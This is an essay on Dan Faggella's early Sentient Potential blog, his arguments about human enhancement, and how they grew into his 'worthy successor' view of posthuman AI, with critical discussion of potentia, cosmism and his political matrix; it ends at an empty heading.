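# Dan Faggella's Sentient Potential blog and the roots of the worthy-successor idea

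## Who Dan Faggella is and what Sentient Potential was

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur, writer and podcast host. He founded Emerj, a market-research firm that studies how businesses use artificial intelligence, and he has spent more than a decade publicly asking what kinds of mind should come after the human one. Since 2024 he has put that question to guests on The Trajectory, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) and the "worthy successor" that he thinks humanity should define and create. In 2013 and 2014 he published essays, and interviews with scientists and philosophers, on a website called Sentient Potential. They discussed how technology might take minds beyond their present human form.

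### Sentience, transhumanism and the posthuman

Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, in particular for feeling good or bad. Delon, in *Agential value*, illustrates this by comparing a cat with a cat food dispenser. Both respond to the world, but there is something it is like to be a cat and nothing it is like to be a dispenser. Delon also explains why this difference matters so much in ethics. On a view common among people who write about animals, a being without experience has no perspective from which things could go well or badly for it, so nobody can owe it anything for its own sake.

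Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Humanity+, an organisation that speaks for the movement, traces it in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* to the humanism of the Enlightenment, with its trust in reason and science. It holds that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable. Faggella (2013) gives an example in an early essay, *Would Technological “Enhancement” Make Us More, or Less, Human?* A cochlear implant lets a deaf person hear, and hardly anyone objects to it. A hypothetical implant could let someone with a perfectly good memory never again forget a fact or a skill. Faggella admitted that he would find this second implant hard to turn down. A transhumanist thinks he would be right to accept it, side effects aside.

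In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) puts the mind at the centre of the movement. Transhumanists, Farman explains, tend to think that a mind comes down to information, which is more basic than the biochemistry of the brain that carries it. If that is right, a mind could in principle run on something other than a brain, and improvement would have no obvious stopping point.

That explains the third word, "posthuman." A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, whose abilities are so different that "human" no longer describes it. If someone's mind moved onto computers and grew there until it could hold a thousand conversations at once and remember them all, it would be a posthuman. A machine with the same abilities that engineers had built from scratch would also count, even though it had never been human.

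### From jiu-jitsu to market research

Faggella earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Rhode Island in 2010 and a master's in positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish, from the University of Pennsylvania in 2011. According to his current Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, he worked under Martin Seligman, the best-known figure in the field, and wrote his thesis on how people develop skills. He was also competing in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a grappling sport, and won a national title in the year he graduated.

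Faggella's thesis turned into a business, Science of Skill, which sold self-defence training online. It took in $2 million in 2016 and made the Inc. 5000, a magazine's ranking of fast-growing American companies. Faggella sold it in February 2017 for more than $1 million, by which time he had another company. *Dan Faggella at TEDxURI 2018* (University of Rhode Island, 2018) introduced him as chief executive of that company, TechEmergence, an AI research firm he had funded with money from the sale.

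The founding date of TechEmergence is a little uncertain. The Lifeboat Foundation's current biography dates it to 2012. A 2015 biography contains the words "Founding in 2013" with the company's name missing, which may refer to TechEmergence. The business certainly existed by 13 August 2013, when the author note under Faggella's essay on enhancement named it. Later biographies are loose about these years. Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, for instance, says he finished a master's in "cognitive science" at Pennsylvania at the end of 2012. Every other biography gives the subject as positive psychology, including the note he supplied in August 2013, and those that date the degree give 2011. The error matters because, according to the same passage, he became convinced at the end of 2012 that the next advances in intelligence and sentience would come from AI and neuroscience, and not merely from new theories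 of the mind. That may well be true, but the account was written later and gets the degree wrong.

The company originally covered a wide range of technologies. Faggella explained on Emerj's website in 2018 that the "tech" in TechEmergence had stood for the emerging technologies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil write about: devices that connect to the brain, some kinds of biotechnology, AI, and some virtual reality. By 2018 the firm covered only AI, and it sold research and advertising to companies that bought or made it. Faggella had picked the new name two years earlier and paid $2,000 for the web address. Faggella (2018) announced in *We have rebranded to Emerj.com!* that the change took effect on 5 December 2018. He stepped back from running the firm in 2025 and remains an adviser.

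His one formal tie to an ethics organisation in this early period came in 2015, when he joined the advisory board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in the transhumanist movement. IEET (2015) had created the board that May, and on 25 June it introduced him as a member when it posted a recording of his talk at a local TEDx event, Faggella (2015), *Tinkering with Consciousness*. Eighteen people had joined the original core by late September, so his seat is better evidence of whom he associated with than of any special standing among them.

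### What the site was for

None of Faggella's biographies gives a launch date for Sentient Potential, but other texts narrow it down. In the late summer of 2013 he wrote *Building a Better Future* for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that focuses on technological catastrophe and has a large roster of expert advisers. The foundation numbers its blog posts, and his comes 39 numbers before *Neo-Democracy* (Ashley, 2013), which was published there on 13 September, so his probably dates from around the start of that month. He wrote that he had come across Lifeboat "just over three months" before and had already been interviewing experts by then, so the interviews go back at least to the spring of 2013. The August author note mentions the site by name. In 2018 he recalled first writing about AI in 2012, which could push the beginnings back further, though he did not say where that writing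 appeared.

The post for Lifeboat is the best account of how he worked. He emailed the foundation to ask whether one of its experts could spare him fifteen or twenty minutes. The foundation forwarded his request to all its members, and he spent the next three months on interviews and articles. His guests came from varied fields. He talked for an hour with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped establish AGI as a field. He also spoke to the philosopher Russell Blackford; Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing; and Soenke Ziesche, who had worked on disaster relief for the United Nations.

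To get comparable answers from such a group, Faggella asked everyone the same question. He asked, in effect, what scientists, business people and leaders could do to move the world forward together when so many well-meaning people disagreed about how. The question was about cooperation, and he deliberately left open what the world should move towards. He hoped for a "better" future in the aggregate, but he thought it dangerous to define the goal. He worried that people who wanted good things would come to treat each other as enemies.

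An older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, MA*, gives Sentient Potential's official purpose as "determining and moving towards the most beneficial transition beyond present human potential" through interviews on moral philosophy, AI, psychology and biotechnology. The wording implies that some transition is coming, or is at least worth having. That is a transhumanist premise, although the author note under the Lifeboat post describes Faggella as "attached to no specific school of thought." The site's name also fits the aim, since it literally refers to what feeling minds could become and doesn't specify human ones.

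Interviews on the site appeared mostly as written articles accompanying recordings. Faggella released the audio as a podcast, which Play Podcasts lists under its present name, *The AI in Business Podcast*, with episodes going back to 7 July 2013. The episode notes for his interview with the economist Robin Hanson that September referred listeners to Sentient Potential for further insights from the conversation, as did the notes for his interview with the technology journalist Klint Finley. Faggella also wrote essays, some of which appeared on other people's sites, including the essay on enhancement, which ran on Singularity Weblog.

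The site also had a companion book, *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism*. It must have existed by about September 2013, because the author note on the Lifeboat post lists it. Robohub's *Daniel Faggella* lists it as on sale at Amazon. Its subtitle, about viewing the future through earlier thinkers, suggests that the book considers what past philosophers would have made of questions about enhancement, but the biographies give no further detail about its contents. The older biography mentions it alongside two manuals on fighting stronger opponents, which suggests that Faggella was dividing his time between transhumanism and fighting.

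The evidence for all this is uneven. The interviews have dates, named guests and, in many cases, recordings. The site's statement of purpose, its list of subjects and the evidence that the book existed come only from short biographical notes, which people usually write about themselves. These notes are good evidence of how Faggella wanted people to see the project, but weaker evidence of what the site contained.

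### One podcast, two sites

From the summer of 2013, Faggella ran TechEmergence and Sentient Potential side by side. According to the August author note, TechEmergence covered startups and emerging technology, while Sentient Potential carried his articles and his interviews with philosophers and other experts. By November he had standard wording for this split. Under an episode about extracting data from biology experiments, Emerj (2013) directed listeners interested in business, from robotic limbs to finding investors, to TechEmergence, and those "interested in the future of humanity" to Sentient Potential for ethics and forecasts "at the Crossroads of Technology and Consciousness."

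Both sites drew on the same podcast, and the order of its episodes shows how the balance between them shifted. The early guests include Karl MacDorman on "our potential post-human future", then Goertzel, de Grey and Hanson in successive weeks of September. Four episodes in a row, from mid-September to early October, directed listeners only to Sentient Potential. Of the fourteen episodes between 18 November 2013 and 9 February 2014, however, nine are about raising money, investing, selling or marketing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's episode, on drugs and brain implants that might take people beyond the human, falls between interviews with a man who makes websites go viral and an angel investor (a wealthy individual who backs young companies). All fourteen still carry the notice for Sentient Potential, so people who came for advice on pitching to investors were also pointed to a site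 about the future of consciousness.

Faggella came closest to explaining why he kept both going in the long post about the change of name in 2018. "Cause first, business model second," he wrote, adding that this had been true since day one. The cause was a good "trajectory of intelligence", and the company was his means of pursuing it. He expected that within 30 to 60 years AI would either remake human experience or produce posthuman intelligence. He thought heads of companies and governments would have a large say in how that went, and that a firm already helping them with AI would have their attention when they faced the bigger question of whether to keep AI as a tool forever or let it develop past human understanding. He conceded that only a handful of his readers were interested in this yet.

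Faggella's claim that the mission came first calls for some caution, because founders like to say this and he was writing five years after the fact, to customers. There is some support for it, though. He sold a profitable company to pay for this one, and the double notices of 2013 are what one would expect from somebody using a business audience to build another kind of audience. He does not explain in the post why the cause needed a separate website. His remark about the handful of interested readers suggests that material on posthuman minds would have seemed out of place on a site for people who had come to learn about patents and funding. This is a guess based on his later words, and he may only have wanted to keep two interests apart.

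### How the name disappeared

Faggella appears to have stopped promoting the name Sentient Potential around the middle of 2014, without any announcement in the places where one might expect it. According to Ubook's listing for *Artificial Intelligence In Industry With Dan Faggella*, the podcast's notes still advertised Sentient Potential in March 2014, but by about September they mentioned only TechEmergence. The biography that accompanied his talk on the IEET's site in June 2015 describes the same purpose in almost the same words, as a global, open-minded and interdisciplinary conversation about the most beneficial steps beyond what people now recognise as human, but it does not mention Sentient Potential. The change in the podcast's notes does not prove that the website closed.

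Faggella continued the writing under his own name. *Pages tagged*, the Machine Ethics podcast's episode index, describes him as head of "Emerj – formerly TechEmergence", so the entry dates from after December 2018. It directs readers to his personal site for his essays and talks. He therefore still had the arrangement of 2013, with a company site for business and a second site for what minds should become. Neither the 2018 announcements nor any of the biographies records when or how he moved the writing, how much of the old site he kept, or whether he revised it. The current Lifeboat biography runs from his degrees to The Trajectory and omits Sentient Potential and the transhumanism book.

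This makes the copies on other people's sites more important as evidence of what he believed at the time. Singularity Weblog lists 13 August 2013 as the date his essay on enhancement was both posted and last modified.

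## The early case for extending the mind, 2013 to 2019

The August essay was not Faggella's first for Singularity Weblog. On 7 May 2013, in *Why Augmentation Isn’t So “Far Out”*, he had already argued that people would probably end up merging with their machines, and for a rather dull reason: the machines would be useful. (The author note under that essay gives Sentient Potential's address, so the site existed by then.)

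People make tools to get things they want, such as a spear to extend the arm or an online encyclopedia to extend the memory. Faggella borrowed an example from Ray Kurzweil, who felt that part of his mind had gone missing when Wikipedia joined a protest strike in January 2012. Faggella added that an early hunter who had to catch a boar with his bare hands would have felt that part of his body was missing. He expected Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, to succeed if it helped people shop or find their way. If it failed, he expected another company's device to do those things instead.

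Faggella admitted that implants would differ in kind from earlier technology. A baby born 50,000 years ago and raised today would grow up with the same faculties as anyone else, because technology so far has changed how people live but not their biology. A memory implant would alter that biology. Still, he thought people would want implants for the same reason they made spears, "attaining an end that we think we desire", and so he called enhancement inevitable. The qualification "we think" matters because people can be eager to buy something and still be wrong about whether it will do them good.

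### From repair to augmentation

In August, Faggella described the path in more detail, arguing that a technology introduced as a repair is later used as an upgrade. Engines first replaced farm animals, and people then put them into cars, chainsaws and helicopters. Eye trackers let stroke patients who cannot speak pick out letters on a screen. Faggella could not believe that the device would stay in the clinic if it also let office workers get through their email twice as fast. Exoskeletons support weak limbs, but a business that could halve its warehouse crew with them would buy them for healthy workers.

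Competition then pushes others to adopt the same enhancements. An old phone is fine while everybody has one, but its owner misses out once everyone else has an iPhone, even though the old phone is no worse than before. Similarly, if one company's staff could answer email without a keyboard, or take a pill that let them get by on thirty minutes of sleep a night, its rivals would have to follow, and eventually other industries would too.

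This is a good argument about how enhancements spread, but a much weaker one that they benefit anyone. If one firm's workers take the sleep pill, they gain several hours a day on their rivals. Once every firm's workers take it, no firm is ahead, and a worker who would rather sleep can't do so without falling behind. The philosopher Susan Schneider, a transhumanist, hopes in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that technology will enhance people's mental lives "should we wish to enhance." Faggella's pill shows how people could end up enhancing themselves without wishing to, even if no law or order required it. He called the slope slippery but didn't treat the loss of choice as a problem.

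Faggella had come close to this point ten days earlier, on 3 August, when the IEET posted *The Ethics of Human Enhancement* (2013), his interview with the academic John Danaher, which compared enhancement in universities with the same debates in sport. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), hardly anyone sees a puzzle in eyeglasses or music lessons, and fairness in competitive activities such as sport and war is one of the issues that make enhancement philosophically difficult. Sport is also hard to square with the claim that enhancement is "inevitable." Performance-enhancing drugs are useful to athletes, and rivals have every reason to copy one another, but sports bodies ban the drugs anyway. Some athletes break the bans, but the bans do change what most athletes do.

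Faggella then took up two objections. The first was "You Want to Turn Me Into a Vacuum Cleaner?" He agreed that nobody would want that, or want to be R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, but he thought people were picturing the machines they already owned. A Roman who heard the word "ship" could not have thought of space travel, and the computers of the 1980s gave little idea of what computers would do thirty years later. He suggested that an implant might make someone a better painter or more alert to beauty, or let them study twelve subjects at once or feel courageous at will, none of which would make them more like a household appliance. He cited Feelix Growing, a European project, as a first sign that machines could handle emotion. Its robot Nao could respond with fear or joy and remember its caretakers' faces, though he conceded that such robots were nowhere near human complexity.

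Some evidence supports Faggella's view of where the resistance came from. *Transhumanism Goes Back To Campus* (Nichols, 2015) describes a semester-long course on transhumanism for students about to graduate. One student said that when he heard about machines that think, he used to think first of R2-D2 and C-3PO, but after the course he thought of Ultron, a far more menacing film robot. Another often left class "having an existential crisis" about what it still meant to be human. This was only one class, but learning more did not remove the unease. Faggella's reply is more effective against people who misunderstand enhancement than against those who understand it and still worry. He half admitted this when he wrote that it would be neglectful not to question moving our "selves" into another "shell."

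The second objection was that nobody could ever do such things. Faggella answered that people had once thought the same about flight, the moon landing and the four-minute mile. He also found Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns "rather convincing," and summarized it as a rough yearly doubling of the computing power a given sum buys. The past successes show that a thing may be possible even if nobody has done it, but they can't show that any particular upgrade will work, because they leave out everything people tried and never managed. Cheaper computing doesn't help much either if nobody knows what in the brain makes one painter better than another. His stronger evidence was that doctors were already using brain implants for repair, allowing patients to move robotic limbs.

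Faggella declined to give a verdict on enhancement as a whole. Early in the essay he rejected a dogmatic stance "for" or "against", but by the end he warned only about the dogmatic "no" and recommended fascination over repulsion. He had reason to lean that way, since he believed that most people rejected the idea by instinct. But his own account of competition gives just as much reason to worry about an unthinking "yes". If he was right about the iPhone and the sleep pill, companies would commit everyone to enhancement before people had properly begun to discuss it.

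### What the experts answered

Within weeks, Faggella published a post for the Lifeboat Foundation that gathered his guests' answers to his standard question about moving the world forward together.

Ben Goertzel answered at the end of his June 2013 interview with Faggella. He noted that philosophy and science were one pursuit a few hundred years ago, when people called scientists "natural philosophers." He predicted that future minds will completely surpass today's notions of science, the universe, cognition and philosophy, which are only constructs of the present. Enhanced intelligence and consciousness will reveal aspects of the material and metaphysical universe that the human perspective cannot. Openness to changes on that scale, and a willingness to leave behind the "shell-like" notions that come with being human, might therefore make the future better. Only the remark about natural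 philosophers is in Goertzel's own words. The rest is Faggella's paraphrase, and the last point, about what might make the future better, could be Faggella's own inference.

Soenke Ziesche gave a much more down-to-earth answer, asking researchers to remember poor people in countries where nobody is doing this research, because the new technologies could easily leave them behind. Faggella noted that Kurzweil thought this unlikely. Logan Streondj, who was designing a spoken programming language, proposed voluntary communities, each trying out its own way of living. Brain researchers might gather in one region and recycling enthusiasts in another, while a global computer pooled what they all learned. He would even have let volunteers set up a community of pillage and chaos, because he thought the others could learn from it. Russell Blackford wanted governments to make policy on traditional liberal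 grounds, to prevent harm or bring some secular benefit. He thought many stem cell laws failed that test because they gave embryos a standing that came from religion.

Faggella found that his guests agreed on working across disciplines, on transparency and on staying free of ideology. By transparency he meant that researchers should share their findings and that others should be able to spot a team working on something terribly destructive. The guests agreed on how to hold the discussion but were far apart on where to go. Blackford had a fixed standard for judging new technology. Goertzel thought philosophy itself would be outgrown. If he was right, Blackford's standard might be outgrown too, and nobody alive could say what "beneficial" would mean to later minds. Faggella listed both men as examples of open-mindedness, although Blackford was recommending a definite political tradition, which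 he valued because he thought it kept dogma out.

Faggella's own view, at the end of the post, is more cautious than Goertzel's. He wanted wisdom to grow along with technological power and described himself as flexible in his opinions, "having never escaped Hume's Fork." The fork is the philosopher David Hume's division of what people can know into truths of logic or definition and facts learned from experience. Statements about what is ultimately good don't fit easily into either category, which is probably why Faggella mentioned it. His plea against making enemies included an exception for approaches that involved "danger or malice." That exception is hard to apply while the goal is undefined, because judging a plan dangerous requires some idea of what needs protecting.

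### The argument from consciousness

He came closest to saying what needs protecting in the talk *Tinkering with Consciousness*. It is older than the IEET's posting of June 2015 suggests: a blog on ethics and psychology that reposted the video gives its publication date as 8 December 2014. The argument appears in a short description that accompanied the recording on both sites, and it runs roughly like this:

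1. Nothing matters outside conscious awareness, which is the "bedrock" of moral relevance.
2. Technology can already alter consciousness, and will soon be able to alter and expand it much further.
3. So how to alter it is a central moral question, and deserves an open-minded global conversation across many fields.

Faggella had already raised the idea in the May 2013 essay, where he called tinkering with consciousness "the ultimate moral precipice" and listed what it might lead to: human-level consciousness made from circuits alone, senses and thought expanded millions of times, and trillions of minds living inside computers. This is probably the closest his dated writings from these years come to a view of posthuman value. He did not claim that any of these outcomes would be good, and he wrote that pointing in one direction as "the answer" seemed "misguided, naive and dangerous."

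The first premise has serious defenders, at least in a weaker form. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues, with some qualifications, that only beings capable of consciousness matter for their own sake. He denies that they must also be able to feel pleasure or suffer. If "sentient" implies such feelings, then on his view "sentient potential" is too narrow a name for what matters. Other philosophers would give moral standing even to some beings without consciousness, if their goals and preferences were complex enough.

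Chalmers's claim also differs from Faggella's premise. Chalmers is talking about which beings matter, while the premise is about what matters, and it leaves out everything that nobody experiences. Suppose a man's friends despise him but hide it so well that he never finds out. His experience is exactly as it would have been with real friends, but many people would say that his life is worse. They can agree that only conscious beings matter and still reject the premise.

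The examples for the second premise are uneven. A chip that lets a paralysed person answer email gives them a new way to communicate, but need not change what it is like to be them. Electrodes that relieve severe depression clearly do change experience. Coffee and sleep do too, so what is new must be how much and how precisely people will be able to change it. With that understood, the conclusion looks sound. Even someone who rejects the first premise can accept it, because it requires only that conscious experience matters a great deal.

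This argument doesn't show that more consciousness is better. If everything good happens in consciousness, so does everything bad, and a mind with a million times the human capacity for feeling might be capable of a million times the agony. Expanding consciousness makes both more good and more bad possible, and we can't tell from the premise which will result. The premise also doesn't settle how to compare different numbers of minds. Two minds whose lives contain six units of good each have a higher total than one mind whose life contains ten, but a lower average. Someone who believes that only experience matters still has to choose between the total and the average before welcoming trillions of minds in computers.

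The argument also doesn't show that humans may be replaced, a view Faggella later moved toward. That would require two more premises, that a new mind's happiness can make up for the loss of people who already exist, and that it can outweigh any claim they have to go on living. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong consider how much this kind of conclusion depends on the principles behind it. They ask whether the philosopher Jonathan Birch's principles, starting with a duty to avoid gratuitous suffering, would require a radical demotion of human interests given recent science and engineering. They take no position on whether readers should then accept the demotion or reject the principles. Faggella's premise alone doesn't support even a demotion. If anything, it is a reason to be careful, because if the replacement were not conscious,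 his own premise would imply that nothing of value was left.

### What enhancement might cost

Faggella's later interviews gave a less flattering account of why people would enhance themselves. *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism* reports his conversation with Nayef Al-Rodhan of the Geneva Center for Security Policy. Singularity Weblog published it on 8 September 2015 with Faggella's old author note, which pointed readers to Sentient Potential. Al-Rodhan saw man as an "emotional, amoral, egoist" who wants power, pride, profit, pleasure and permanence, meaning a long life. He found it ironic that human nature would drive people to change human nature. Al-Rodhan's account fits the usefulness argument of 2013 well but makes it less comforting, because people who buy upgrades for power and pride will not necessarily end up wiser. He wanted cooperation up to the international level and did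 not expect companies to ask for regulation.

Other writers on the same site asked what people might lose even if they got what they wanted. In *Transhumanism Needs to Establish a Meaning to Life* (January 2015), Matt Frohlich discussed Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are free of pain and failure. He argued that they are happy but their lives are meaningless, partly because they have no adversity to overcome.

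Faggella turned to a similar value in *Challenge, Enhancement & Martial Arts*, an article in the October/November 2019 issue of Philosophy Now. He had begun taking jiu-jitsu and philosophy seriously at about the same time, and he used jiu-jitsu to test philosophical ideas. Martial arts interested him because they usually teach a moral code along with physical skills, and because nearly all of them treat overcoming difficulty, including the fighter's own limitations, as a central aim. He did not, however, consider fighting a higher activity than golf or painting. He cited Forrest Morgan's 1992 book *The Martial Way*, in which meeting a challenge head-on is a matter of "acknowledging your warriorship." He then asked how challenge bears on a productive and fulfilled life once people can enhance themselves.

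In 2013 Faggella had listed martial arts among the subjects he wanted an implant to help him learn faster, and he had imagined switching on courage at will. If part of the value of jiu-jitsu lies in getting past one's own limits, an implant that installed the skill would take away some of that value. An implant that raised those limits would take away less, because the enhanced fighter could look for stronger opponents and start struggling again. The magazine's summary, that Faggella "uses technology to reevaluate what it is to be challenged", is compatible with either kind of implant. Someone who cares about challenge has to ask whether an upgrade leaves anything difficult to do, and the essay on the sleep pill and the iPhone did not address that question.

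## From extended minds to a worthy successor

Faggella's early essays began with a person who gets an upgrade, such as a better memory or a longer working day, and still exists afterward. By 2018 he was asking whether people should let AI develop past human understanding, which left the decision to humans but shifted the growth from human minds to AI.

In an early 2024 interview with Koetsier, *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella explained why he had moved away from hopes of merging with machines. Asked whether he would upload himself or run cords into his skull, he called merging with a great AI a "sparkling and lovely vision" but doubted that it would happen. He argued that people don't give goldfinches a say in criminal law or in where the sewers go, and he could not see what a human mind would contribute to one a billion times faster and more creative. He now saw enhancement as a stage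 on the way to something else, since connecting brains to computers might still help engineers reach AGI.

Faggella's 2013 essays already contained most of what this step requires, although he did not draw the conclusion at the time. He thought competition would push everyone to adopt whatever worked best. If minds can also run on something other than a brain, the best performer may eventually be a machine with no human part, and an enhanced person would be in the same position as the office worker who refused the sleep pill.

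His hopes for individual people were modest. A "sugar cube" of computing hardware might hold uploaded human minds and give them a trillion years of simulated bliss, perhaps in six hours of ordinary time. He described this as charity, which would last until the greater intelligence found a productive use for the hardware.

### The definition and the criteria

The earliest firmly dated use of "worthy successor" is from 3 May 2024, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, released the podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). The episode has a segment of about fifteen minutes called "What is a worthy successor?" Faggella probably coined the term somewhat earlier. He used it with Koetsier soon after both attended BGI24, a conference on beneficial AGI in Panama City early that year, and spoke of it as a term he already had. Wood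 and Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast and heard him in Panama, also discussed it with him and linked to his essay, *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*.

In that essay, a worthy successor is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person should gladly prefer that it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella describing it instead as something that surpasses the whole of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value." Sutner does not name the source of the quote, so Faggella may have revised the essay or just described the idea differently elsewhere.

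The two wordings differ. The one Sutner quotes compares the successor with humanity, and the word "subsequently" makes its moral value follow from its abilities. The essay's version treats ability and moral value as separate requirements and adds that people must prefer the successor to humanity. A machine could outperform everyone alive and still not meet this last requirement, because people might have good reasons not to want it in charge.

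Faggella says a worthy successor must have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a term from biology that literally means "self-making", and he uses it for the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. A machine that felt a great deal but never changed would not qualify, and neither would one that spread across the galaxy without feeling anything. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) asked him about both traits and about whether it matters if an AI is sentient.

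### Potentia

The case for autopoiesis rests on *potentia*, one of two Latin words the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza used for power. According to the scholarly entry *Power*, *potentia* usually means causal efficacy, the power to act, and Spinoza kept *potestas* for a different sense. One of Spinoza's basic claims, Hübner explains in *Essence as power, or Spinoza on heartbreak*, is that the essence of any existing thing is its power, the striving by which it does whatever it does. In the *Ethics*, that striving is first of all an effort to go on existing.

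Faggella uses "potentia" for the whole range of powers by which living things persist and act, including shells, eyesight, memory, reasoning, love and consciousness itself. His argument starts with how that range has grown. Amino acids gave way to more complex cells, then to fish with legs and eventually to people, and a human life contains a richness that no amino acid has. Nothing at the earlier stages indicated what would follow. Faggella infers that there is presumably as much richness above humans as between humans and amino acids. In his view, the great moral good is for that growth to go on, through whatever kind of being can continue it.

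Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes potentia to mean, as far as he can tell, "the spark of life." Because a spark is either there or not, this reading misses that potentia can grow and acquire new kinds of power, which allows Faggella to rank a future mind above a present one.

Faggella once said that nothing matters outside conscious awareness, but the sugar cube example suggests that he also values something besides how good a life feels. If good experience were all that mattered, a trillion years of bliss would be an excellent use of a computer. Yet he expects the great intelligence to end it in order to do something "actually productive", and he doesn't object. He calls this second ground of value potentia. He also has a practical reason to value it, since a blissful mind that cannot keep itself going will not stay blissful for long.

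David Pearce, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, takes the opposite view. In a September 2026 episode of The Trajectory, he argued that pleasure and pain reveal the world's built-in measure of what is bad, and that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out suffering throughout the living world. On that view, new powers matter only for their effect on how lives feel. Faggella can reply that a fish would have made the same mistake about fish pleasures. But that reply depends on later kinds of value being higher, and not just different, which is the point in dispute.

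The concept also combines the ability to survive with richness, though a species can lose some of its richness and still survive. Tapeworms descend from animals with a gut and have lost it, and some cave fish have lost their eyes, yet both persist well. These losses don't matter if value follows from the ability to survive. But if value follows from richness, survival is only a means, and a successor that shed its abilities to spread faster would be a disaster. Autopoiesis helps Faggella here, since it requires new powers to keep appearing, but nothing in the history of life guarantees that the best survivor will also be the richest mind.

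Spinoza supports Faggella less than their shared use of the word "potentia" suggests. Critical Legal Thinking's *Power (potentia)* (2013) describes potentia as a key element of Spinoza's theory of natural right. Spinoza wrote that big fish eat little fish by natural right, meaning that their right extends as far as their power. He did not claim that this makes the world better, and he rejected the idea that nature works towards goals. In the preface to Part IV of the *Ethics*, he also denied that a thing gains by becoming a grander kind of thing, writing that a horse is destroyed just as much if it turns into a man as if it turns into an insect. Read that way, a human being who gives way to a greater mind is destroyed rather than made more powerful, and Spinoza held that everything strives against its own destruction. Faggella takes from Spinoza the idea that to be something is to have powers,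 but adds the idea of upward progress himself.

### Cosmism, Russian and otherwise

Faggella calls his wider outlook "axiological cosmism." Axiology is the study of value, and cosmism covers views that place human purpose in the growth of life and mind throughout the universe. He combines them to say that the purpose of intelligence is to expand what is possible and valuable, not merely to serve human needs.

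Russian cosmism, an older movement, was similar in scale but had a different sense of duty. Filosofia's *Cosmism* defines it as "active evolutionism", the view that the human mind can and must regulate and transform the laws of nature. According to e-flux, the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fedorov founded the movement, and his followers took his ideas in both scientific and religious directions. Genovese (2023), in *Dark Cosmism*, describes a programme for overcoming death, travelling through the cosmos and resurrecting ancestors. Fedorov thought the living had a duty to bring back the dead so that nobody would be left behind, whereas Faggella thinks present people owe something to minds that don't exist yet, and he expects to be left behind himself.

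Ben Goertzel, whom Faggella had interviewed in 2013, has a looser version of cosmism. *What Is Cosmism?* defines it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, which seeks joy, growth and freedom for all beings and treats every belief as open to revision. Goertzel largely sets aside what earlier writers meant by the word. He does have a Russian connection, having dedicated *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) to the Soviet-American scientist Valentin Turchin, whom he describes as a cosmist through and through. He and the futurist Giulio Prisco also wrote ten "Cosmist Convictions", which *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) compares with Cannon's own Mormon transhumanism. The convictions begin with the prediction that humans will merge with technology, and they allow for some people to remain human while others grow into something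 else. Faggella is less confident that either group would have much of a place in the future.

Faggella could have got his cosmism from Goertzel, but their contact doesn't show that he did. They have been in touch since 2013, Goertzel was the lead organiser of the Panama conference, and he later appeared in the Worthy Successor series on The Trajectory. Faggella credits Spinoza for potentia, and he told Koetsier that most of his ideas come from combining old books with conversations with people who run AI projects. He doesn't acknowledge a debt to Goertzel in these exchanges. Both men had also read Kurzweil and Bostrom, so a common source would explain much of the resemblance.

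### The matrix

Faggella presented the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix at the Panama conference. The grid plots the future people want against the methods they would use to reach it. He thought that sorting everyone into accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe, hid most of the disagreement. The placements below are his, except for the bottom-right one, which is Koetsier's.

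| | 1. Preservation: nothing that goes beyond humans | 2. Progression: enhancement and strong AI, with humans at the core | 3. Ascension: intelligence far beyond humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled:** strict national and international rules | Roman Yampolskiy, on the border with A2 | | |
| **B. Collaborative:** treaties and international bodies | | Yoshua Bengio | Dan Faggella |
| **C. Open:** no regulation | | | Libertarian accelerationists |

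The clearest contrast is between Faggella and Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. According to Faggella, Yampolskiy thinks AI should be a tool at most, and that only stringent control will keep humanity from being destroyed. Faggella also describes him as giving no weight to posthuman value, however rich the posthuman's experience, and as caring instead about his children and his own consciousness. Faggella shares some of the fear but disagrees about the value, so they would still disagree even if AGI were proven safe to build. The matrix is useful because it separates disagreement about danger from disagreement about what would be worth having.

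Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, falls between them. Faggella reports that Bengio is open to an eventual ascension but wants it to be gradual, with sympathy for the people and other life that exist now. Eight or nine years earlier, Bengio had more or less dismissed AI risk in one of Faggella's polls. He later told Faggella that the systems he worked on had seemed too stupid to become dangerous, and that he had not wanted to face the thought that his life's work might help end humanity.

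The two axes aren't fully independent. Faggella noticed that people who want preservation tend to move towards control, because nobody can stop brain implants and advanced AI everywhere without strong enforcement. The third column also combines two hopes that many people would separate. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, notes that many people who want posthumans want them to be transformed versions of humans, such as uploaded minds, and reject handing the world to a separate AI. Both this group and people who favor such a handover would fall under ascension, though only the first group expects to be part of the future it wants.

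### Why he is not a simple accelerationist

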